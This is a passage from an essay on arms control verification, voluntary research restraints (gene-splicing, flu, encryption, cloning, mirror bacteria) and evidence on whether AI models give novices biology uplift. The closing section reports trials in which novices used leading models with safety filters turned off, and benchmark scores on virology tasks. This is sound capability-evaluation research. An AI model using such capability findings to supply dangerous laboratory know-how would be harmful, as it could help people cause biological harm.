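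Defensive research stays legal under the Biological Weapons Convention because every country has to treat natural disease, and because states that gave up germ weapons still feared that others might attack them. The treaty sets no maximum quantities and doesn't list forbidden experiments. Whether a laboratory's large stock of anthrax bacteria breaks the treaty depends on why the laboratory has it, and no international official has the right to inspect the laboratory to find out.

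Since the late 1980s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to report each year on their high-security laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks. Only slightly more than half do. A secretariat of four people collects the reports, and nobody checks them. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not a suspicious factory.

In October 2022 Russia used its right to complain to the Security Council, alleging that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and ten members abstained. Most governments considered the accusation unfounded, but without inspectors, no trusted body could examine it and confirm that it was.

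The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention came close to having inspectors. They began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, and set up a new organisation to visit some of them and investigate suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. That December it proposed ending the negotiations, and the conference reviewing the treaty adjourned for a year.

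American officials argued that the visits would expose biodefence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets without catching cheaters, who could do the forbidden work in a small undeclared room. Supporters replied that inspections could be useful without catching everyone, because keeping weapons work out of a state's large, well-equipped declared laboratories makes it slower and more expensive. The American argument was strong for small programmes but much weaker for large ones, which would need big sites and many staff. Weeks after the rejection, journalists revealed Project Bacchus, the kind of defensive project that visitors might have asked difficult questions about.

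In December 2022 the parties created a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification among its topics. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In December 2024 it failed to agree on two less controversial bodies, one to promote scientific cooperation and one to review new science. It hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but in November 2026 *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reported that the convention still had no independent inspectors.

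The agenda is getting longer. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) calls for new measures to cover AI-enabled risks and threats to farming and military equipment as well as to people. These dangers are real, but adding them gives governments more to disagree about.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union committed the worst known violation of the biological convention. It signed the treaty in 1972 and became one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official records. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but developed germ weapons.

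Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its peak. Some of its institutes did real civilian research, which made the cover convincing. Managers told many scientists that the United States was cheating too. The secrecy hid the programme's size from Western governments for some 15 years, though Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews suggest that it also slowed the work.

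One strong clue that the Soviet Union was violating the biological weapons ban came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists thought this plausible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not visit the city until the early 1990s, when it mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory.

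Insiders revealed the full programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to intelligence officers. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

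After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Soviet leaders instead of accusing them publicly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This case fits that pattern, though the two governments also had good reason not to humiliate a Soviet leader who was withdrawing from Eastern Europe.

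The programme is a problem for prohibitionists who hope that a ban will shrink the supply of experts. Tens of thousands of people practised the forbidden skills under a ban that had no inspectors. The ban probably did more to reduce expertise in countries that obeyed it, where weapons laboratories closed and nobody trained successors.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors with far greater powers than any treaty provides. Economic sanctions would remain until the inspectors were satisfied. They oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, many more than Iraq had first admitted having.

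Iraq at first denied having made biological weapons. It had signed the biological convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991. Inspectors became suspicious when trade records showed that it had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing germs for weapons but said it had never loaded them into any. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected to Jordan, and Iraq conceded that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. Iraq had claimed that its main germ factory made animal feed. Inspectors had it demolished in 1996.

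In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) write that the United States learned about most of Iraq's programme only through a chance defection. This gives the inspectors too little credit, because they had already forced a partial admission by checking imports. But they had access to records and buildings all over a defeated country, and Iraq still avoided admitting to the programme for four years.

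By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it planned to resume them once the sanctions ended and kept the experts it would need. The inspections had destroyed the weapons and factories, but the experts still had their skills, which made other governments reluctant to believe that Iraq had stopped. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles.

### When inspections reveal too much

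Coe and Vaynman use a trade-off between transparency and security to explain why Iraq would have obstructed weapons inspectors even if it had nothing left to hide by 2003. An inspection must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but it may also show the state's enemies how to attack it.

Their model begins with a state that is tempted to build a weapon in secret. Leaving out a small discount for later payoffs, the state will keep a deal when

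[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. The state gains *G* if it gets the weapon, which happens with probability *λ*, and spends *k* on the attempt. The left side represents what the state risks. *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer for good behaviour. The state loses *S* if the weapon works, because everyone then knows, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability *τ*.

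Suppose that *λ* is 10 percent, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The temptation is then 5, and to make cheating unattractive, inspectors must detect at least 44 percent of failed attempts. If *G* falls to 40, they need to detect only 22 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why inspections do not have to be perfect, as supporters of the 2001 protocol argued, and why a more decisive weapon needs closer inspection.

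Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections did nothing but reveal whether a state was complying, some level of openness would always make a deal possible. But openness may also help the inspecting side win a war. If this advantage grows quickly as inspectors see more, no level of inspection reveals enough for one side while remaining safe for the other.

This problem was severe in Iraq. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he slept. They also wanted to question the security office that had concealed the weapons, but that office was also responsible for protecting him. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at such places, and American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

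The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles was more successful. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Negotiators settled on inspecting one production plant on each side. A sensor at the Soviet plant could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

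Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. The OPCW comes fairly close to this, and it lets states shield unrelated secrets during inspections. But a neutral body helps only if states trust it, and Saddam had good reason not to trust the inspectors in Iraq.

Coe and Vaynman's argument fits America's objections in 2001, although they do not study the biological convention. A biodefence laboratory's records may reveal which germs a country cannot yet protect its soldiers against. An inspector who needs those records to confirm that the work is defensive could also learn which germs to use in an attack.

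### Telling weapons work from civilian work

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why this problem is worse for some technologies than others. They consider how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. An agreement needs closer inspection when the two uses look alike, but inspectors see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

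They applied this to 24 technologies, several of which changed over time, giving 29 cases in all:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Possible without intrusive inspections: warships |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone": biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones |

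Nuclear technology looks much the same whether it is used for electricity or bombs, but it is separate from most other military work, so a state can let inspectors into an enrichment plant without exposing its conventional forces. Chemical weapons work was also a specialised military activity, but civilian chemistry is widespread. Companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and the treaty's drafters accepted some.

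Bans are harder to enforce on biotechnology because the organisms are microscopic, the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and biology is used throughout medicine, farming and industry. Vaynman and Volpe found that states failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in this "dead zone", where civilian use is widespread and hard to tell apart from military use.

The one exception was the biological convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because its lack of verification made it a flawed agreement. That is reasonable if the theory is about which treaties can have inspectors, but not if it is about which treaties can exist, because then the theory would be confirmed whether or not states signed a treaty.

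Technology also cannot explain when chemical weapons inspections were adopted. Vaynman and Volpe place chemical weapons in the same category from 1850 to 2020, yet the 1925 Geneva Protocol had no inspections and the 1993 convention has some of the most intrusive ever agreed. Politics changed between the two agreements, as the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory in the late 1980s and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology is one influence among many. Their evidence suggests that biological inspections would be difficult, but it does not suggest that they were impossible.

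### Do treaties achieve their aims?

A few famous cases may give a misleading picture of treaties as a whole. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to collect every study that had measured a treaty's effects. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and kept 224 quantitative studies. They then combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies in a meta-analysis to see whether the estimated effects were in the same direction.

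Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Hoffman and colleagues also compared features that negotiators can choose, and only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make other kinds of treaty work better. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, therefore advises policymakers to include them. When treaties did have effects, these seemed to come more from changing what governments considered normal than from long legal processes, which gives some support to people who hope to stigmatise a technology.

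This is a reason not to assume that a signed ban will work, but it is weak evidence about weapons treaties in particular. Researchers have measured the effects of only a small and probably unrepresentative share of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. Governments also choose which treaties to join, so selection effects like those in the studies of civilian nuclear aid can make a treaty look more or less effective than it is.

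Rare disasters are particularly hard to study this way. If a ban cut the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, the expected number of attacks over 50 years would fall from one to one half. No statistical test could reliably detect that halving from a single world's history.

### The three regimes compared

The table uses the IAEA's budget for 2026. The staff and budget figures for the chemical and biological treaties are approximate and a few years old.

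| | Nuclear: NPT | Chemical: Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological: Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it bans** | Nuclear weapons for every party except five | Developing, making, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons | Developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons |
| **What it allows, and how** | Civilian nuclear work under safeguards | Industrial, medical and protective work, with declarations and limits on the most dangerous chemicals | Medical, protective and other peaceful work; any licensing is left to national law |
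| **Who inspects** | IAEA | OPCW | Nobody |
| **Staff and budget** | Just over 275 inspectors; €442 million for the whole agency, including €171 million for verification | About 500 staff; roughly €80 million a year | A secretariat of four; about $1.4 million a year around 2020 |
| **Known violations** | Iraq's secret programme; North Korea; IAEA findings against Iran | Syria's attacks and hidden weapons; Novichok poisonings, which Western governments attribute to Russia; riot control agents in Ukraine, with responsibility disputed | The Soviet programme; Iraq's programme, although Iraq had signed but not ratified |
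| **Sanctions used** | Security Council sanctions on Iran and North Korea; military attacks on Iran outside the treaty | Suspension of Syria's voting rights from 2021 to 2026; national sanctions on Syria and Russia; American-led strikes on Syria outside the treaty | None under the treaty; the Security Council disarmed Iraq after a war over Kuwait |

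## Whether research and publication can be restrained

The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties ban weapons but leave most research legal. Joy wanted scientists to go further and give up some research. Since 1939, scientists, funders and governments have tried many times to stop particular kinds of research or the publication of results.

### Pauses that scientists called themselves

In July 1974 American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments whose risks nobody could yet judge. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

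University laboratories seem to have kept to the pause. The secret Soviet germ-weapons programme was starting at about the same time, and a letter in a scientific journal gave its managers no reason to stop. The pause gave scientists time to agree on precautions, but it did not reduce the number of people with the skill, and that number grew quickly once work resumed.

The next famous pause concerned H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between mammals. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year. Nobody is known to have broken it, but the people who decided when to end it were the ones who wanted to do the experiments.

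An attempt to censor the two teams' papers failed sooner. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. The board reversed itself in March, partly because officials had found no practical way to give the full papers only to people who needed them. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before publishing, but it granted one, and both papers had appeared in full by June.

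### Cutting off the money

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) identified 21 affected projects but eventually let ten of them continue. When the pause ended in December 2017, officials set up a new review process. They soon approved work at Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories, whose teams had stayed together through three years without this funding.

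President Trump ordered a tougher policy on high-risk life sciences research in May 2025. That spring, the NIH sent grant holders two notices about terminating or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function" work, both listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The White House approved a permanent policy on 20 July 2026, replacing rules from 2024, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Under the policy, some research should not go ahead at home or abroad "in any circumstance" (United States Government, 2026).

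Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of germs, whereas the new ones depend on what an experiment might lead to. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, counts seven prohibited categories. Scientists must assess borderline projects before applying for money, and an independent body reviews them. Institutions that break the rules may lose future federal funding. Work done purely on computers is mostly exempt.

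Wain-Hobson supports the policy, but he quotes the American Society for Microbiology's complaint that its definitions are broad and its penalties high. He dismisses this too quickly. A scientist who cannot tell whether an experiment is forbidden, and whose whole university could lose its funding, has good reason to avoid permitted experiments too. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), so nobody can yet measure its effects.

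Like the earlier funding pause, the policy generally does not bind private laboratories. The exception is work with the germs and toxins on the Federal Select Agent Program's list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

### What a funding limit did to stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. He did not restrict private funding. Scientists who wanted to use newer lines had to find other money and keep that work physically separate from their federal projects. Many of the approved lines were of little medical use because mouse cells had contaminated them.

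In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern measured the effect of US restrictions on stem cell research. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important early articles in the field, and compared the number by American authors with the number by foreign authors. American science was losing ground to other countries anyway, so they made the same comparison for 51 early articles on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Both fields had breakthroughs in 1998, but the government did not restrict RNA interference.

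This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that before the policy, Americans and foreigners each wrote 100 papers a year on stem cells and 100 on RNA interference. Afterwards, Americans wrote 60 stem-cell papers a year and foreigners wrote 150, a ratio of 0.4. In RNA interference, Americans wrote 270 and foreigners wrote 300, a ratio of 0.9, which shows how far Americans would have fallen behind without the policy. Dividing 0.4 by 0.9 gives 0.44, so the policy cut American stem-cell output by about 56 percent.

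American output fell by an estimated 59 percent, nearly, in 2002 and 2003 and by 29 percent in 2004 to 2007, though by 2007 it was statistically indistinguishable from foreign output. The 25 leading American universities lost about a third of their output on average but recovered almost completely, while other American institutions lost 46 percent and recovered only partly. The leading universities could raise money elsewhere. Harvard's new stem-cell institute, for example, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who worked with foreign colleagues were also less affected.

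The study counts only research that built on discoveries made before the policy, so it would miss entirely new approaches. When Furman and colleagues used other kinds of stem-cell research for comparison, they found a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They warn that this comparison is unreliable because scientists could easily move between the two kinds of work. Such moves would have kept many of the relevant skills in use.

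A funding ban on dangerous virus experiments might be more effective than the limit on stem-cell funding was. Donors and companies were eager to replace the government's money for stem-cell research because it could lead to valuable treatments, but few of them have a reason to pay for making a virus more contagious.

### Secrets that outsiders can work out

Physicists tried to restrain publication before the first atomic bomb existed. In 1939 Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. From 1940 American journals held back papers on uranium, and this restraint lasted through the war because most physicists wanted it and many soon worked for the government. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on the subject and warned Stalin that they must be building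 a bomb.

The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons data secret from the moment of discovery, a rule known as "born secret". The rule faced its main test in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine about how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had worked it out from unclassified sources and interviews. In March a federal judge forbade the magazine to publish the article. The judge reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom of speech, but one in its favour could contribute to a nuclear war.

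The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the government could constitutionally suppress information that a private citizen had worked out.

The judge's fear has not come true so far. Only India and North Korea have since claimed a first hydrogen bomb test, and both already had large nuclear programmes. This is weak evidence that the article was harmless, since nobody knows who used it. But it fits the Nth Country Experiment, in which the design was the easier part.

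### Encryption

In the 1950s the US government put encryption on its list of munitions, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. This worked while few people outside governments studied codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and other academics quickly built on it. The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes, persuaded some of them to submit papers for review before publication, but it could not compel them.

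In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case. The export rules exempted printed books, so his supporters published the program's code as a book, which people overseas could scan and turn back into software.

Commercial pressure weakened the controls even more. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export only software with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. In 1995 a student in France broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using spare computing time. Online shops needed stronger encryption, and foreign companies could sell it. In 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed a compromise, the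 Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls but let police with legal authority decrypt them. Companies and civil liberties groups opposed it, and the administration gave it up.

The courts did less than many accounts suggest. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A trial judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. An appeal panel agreed by two to one in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

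*Junger v. Daley* began when the law professor Peter Junger learned that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but needed a licence to send its programs electronically. In April 2000 an appeals court held that the US Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not decide whether the export rules were unconstitutional, and sent the case back to the lower court. The government had already dropped most of the controls that January. The controls had kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years without stopping people from learning how it works.

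### Cloned and edited babies

Bans on cloning babies have lasted much longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and many countries soon outlawed human reproductive cloning. A religious group claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and no case has been confirmed since. Expertise in cloning animals still grew. Companies clone pets and livestock, and Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018.

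Editing the genes of embryos has proved harder to stop. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born in China from embryos he had edited. A third child with edited genes was born later. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the practice since 2003 but carried no serious penalty, and a court later found that his team had forged an ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none warned about them publicly.

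Most scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment with edited embryos. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and convicted two colleagues. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. He left prison in 2022 and opened a new laboratory in Beijing, so the punishment did not remove his expertise.

No other births from edited embryos have become public. But commercial interest is growing, and in 2025 the American company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. If wealthy parents start wanting the procedure, governments will find it harder to rely on scientists' disapproval.

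### Mirror life

The newest restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but living things overwhelmingly use only one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

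In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to work on creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report on the risks, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, as might the viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check. The bacterium could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants.

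In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would be at a gross competitive disadvantage and would not survive well. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on them, but that the evidence they could evade immune systems is less certain. Researchers could study some of these questions without moving closer to creating a mirror organism.

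The call has worked so far. Several of the scientists who signed it had once hoped to make mirror cells, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team with that aim. Members of the group write in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, everyone has stopped trying to create mirror bacteria. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and that some scientists may still try.

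There is no binding global ban on creating mirror organisms, and many of the funding rules do not cover private work. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium, and that the July 2026 US policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists met in Singapore that September to develop recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare for government regulation of key technologies.

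The hardest question is which research a ban should cover. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and a UN advisory board judges their risks to be low, according to the United Nations University. Ireland describes a dispute over mirror ribosomes, reversed versions of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. They could make drug production easier, but they would remove a major obstacle to creating a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would prefer that nobody made them, but could accept them if nobody ever put one into a cell. He thinks an immediate ban on work aimed directly at creating mirror life would be uncontroversial.

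Permitted research keeps adding to the expertise needed to build a mirror cell. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living parts, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Similar methods could one day help someone build a mirror cell, although this cell was not one and was not alive in the usual sense.

Kalra and colleagues argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. They say adaptive rules would help little, since there would be few reliable warning signs. They also reject secrecy, because the materials and skills are already available around the world. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying.

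This resembles Joy's reading of America's decision to abandon biological weapons, but it might not persuade a government that thought it could control the organism as a weapon.

### Why some restraints lasted

The cases differ in how much money was at stake, who could do the work and whether scientists agreed with the restriction:

| Restraint | Commercial demand | Who could do the work | Scientists' views | Result |
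|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing pause, 1974–75 | Small at first | A few laboratories | Mostly in favour | Held for seven months |
| Flu pause, 2012–13 | Very small | A few high-security laboratories | The leading researchers agreed | Held for a year |
| US encryption controls, 1950s–2000 | Very large by the 1990s | Anyone with training and a computer | Academics mostly opposed | Collapsed |
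| US stem-cell funding limit, 2001–09 | Hopes of new treatments | Specialist laboratories | Mostly opposed | Output recovered by 2007 |
| Bans on cloning babies | Small | Specialists with access to fertility clinics | Strongly in favour | No confirmed births |
| Bans on editing babies' genes | Uncertain but growing | Specialists with access to fertility clinics | Mostly in favour | Three known births |
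| Call not to create mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Possible use in making drugs | Nobody yet | Mostly in favour | No known attempt since |

Agreement among scientists seems to matter most, since both restrictions that most of them opposed failed or faded. But scientists may agree more readily to give up something that few people want, so the table cannot separate the effect of their opinions from that of commercial demand. The table also covers only seven cases and would omit any breach that stayed secret.

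Research that requires special facilities is also easier to restrain because more people have a chance to notice it. Cloning or editing a baby, for example, requires a clinic, a pregnancy and eventually a child. But someone can improve an encryption program alone and send it around the world in seconds, which suggests that a ban on publishing better AI algorithms would be hard to enforce.

The cases support part of the claim that law cannot stop dangerous expertise from accumulating. None of these restraints clearly reduced the number of experts, because scientists used similar skills in permitted work or resumed the forbidden work later. But the cloning bans suggest that people can refrain from a dangerous or unwanted step for decades while the skills it needs keep improving. That may be sufficient when one breach harms a few people, but a single scientist as determined as He Jiankui might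 be enough to cause a catastrophe with a mirror bacterium that could spread worldwide.

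## Whether AI systems put dangerous expertise within reach of novices

He Jiankui was a trained scientist with a laboratory and a team, and few people could have done what he did. If an AI system can supply skills that scientists spend years acquiring, someone with no training could take the dangerous step, so agreement among scientists will protect people less. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an aid, such as an AI system, raises a person's chance of completing a dangerous task. Most of the evidence on uplift concerns biology.

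### Mentors and robots

An AI system could act as a mentor to a novice, who could describe a failed experiment or upload a photograph of it and get suggestions about what went wrong and what to try next. A textbook can help only if its author foresaw the problem. Jasper Götting, of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting a complete answer to a typed question is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

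An AI system could also direct the laboratory work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, connected its GPT-5 model to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how GPT-5 designed experiments, software checked that the robots could perform them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. In six months the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a harmless test protein by 40 percent.

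People still did a lot of the thinking. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that people chose the problem and set the limits of the experiments. The biggest improvement came when GPT-5 gained internet access and data analysis tools, but the team also improved the biological ingredients at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5. A novice would also have to rent such a laboratory, and its owner could see what the robots were making.

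### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on AI as a mentor comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

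The participants worked alone, using a virus that does not cause disease, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no teacher or written procedure, and had to work out which materials to request.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

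AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. That gap could be due to chance, but it was wider and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of every 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, this implies that about 28 would with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. Mid-2025 models could therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, though a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

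The interval applies only to those models and to ordinary novices with four hours of training in how to use them. It also describes single tasks, not a whole attack. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, either of which could stop an attacker. But an attacker might have much longer than eight weeks.

The 6.6 percent is worrying in itself. Five people with little experience, no teacher and no AI completed the core tasks once they were given a laboratory. Access to laboratories and materials therefore matters even if AI gives novices no extra help.

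### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the trial participants' notebooks and conversations and found another explanation for some of the failures. At first the trial had seemed to support the view that chatbots can't teach laboratory skill.

One task began with planning on a computer and ended with work by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 had finished, which suggested that about four in five failed during the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan for their last attempt, so up to 41 percent of that group succeeded.

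The 41 percent may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose a good plan may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, some errors that looked like a lack of hand skill came from the models' bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but no published trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models in a physical laboratory.

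### Written tests

AI systems do far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in virology experiments. On a typical question, test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list. With six statements there are 64 possible answers, so guessing rarely works. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

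In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave this test and seven others to novices, some with mid-2025 AI models and some with only the internet. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. Across all eight tests, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to 17 percent. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

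The study was small, with only ten people taking most of the written tests. In one exercise, everyone received the key scientific paper, and those with AI did no better than those without. This suggests that much of AI's value in the other tests came from finding information, though a mistake in the instructions makes the result less reliable.

Even a very good score leaves out much of what a laboratory worker does. The developer of the model Beam ranks it among the best on the virology test, but the results in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omit the 172 of 279 questions that require images. Judging by eye whether cells are healthy is one of the skills people usually call tacit.

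Choosing what to do next is also harder than answering a question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria based on what the scientists chose. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. The scientists' choice may not have been the only good one, so 41 percent probably understates the agents' ability somewhat.

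### Two thresholds at Anthropic

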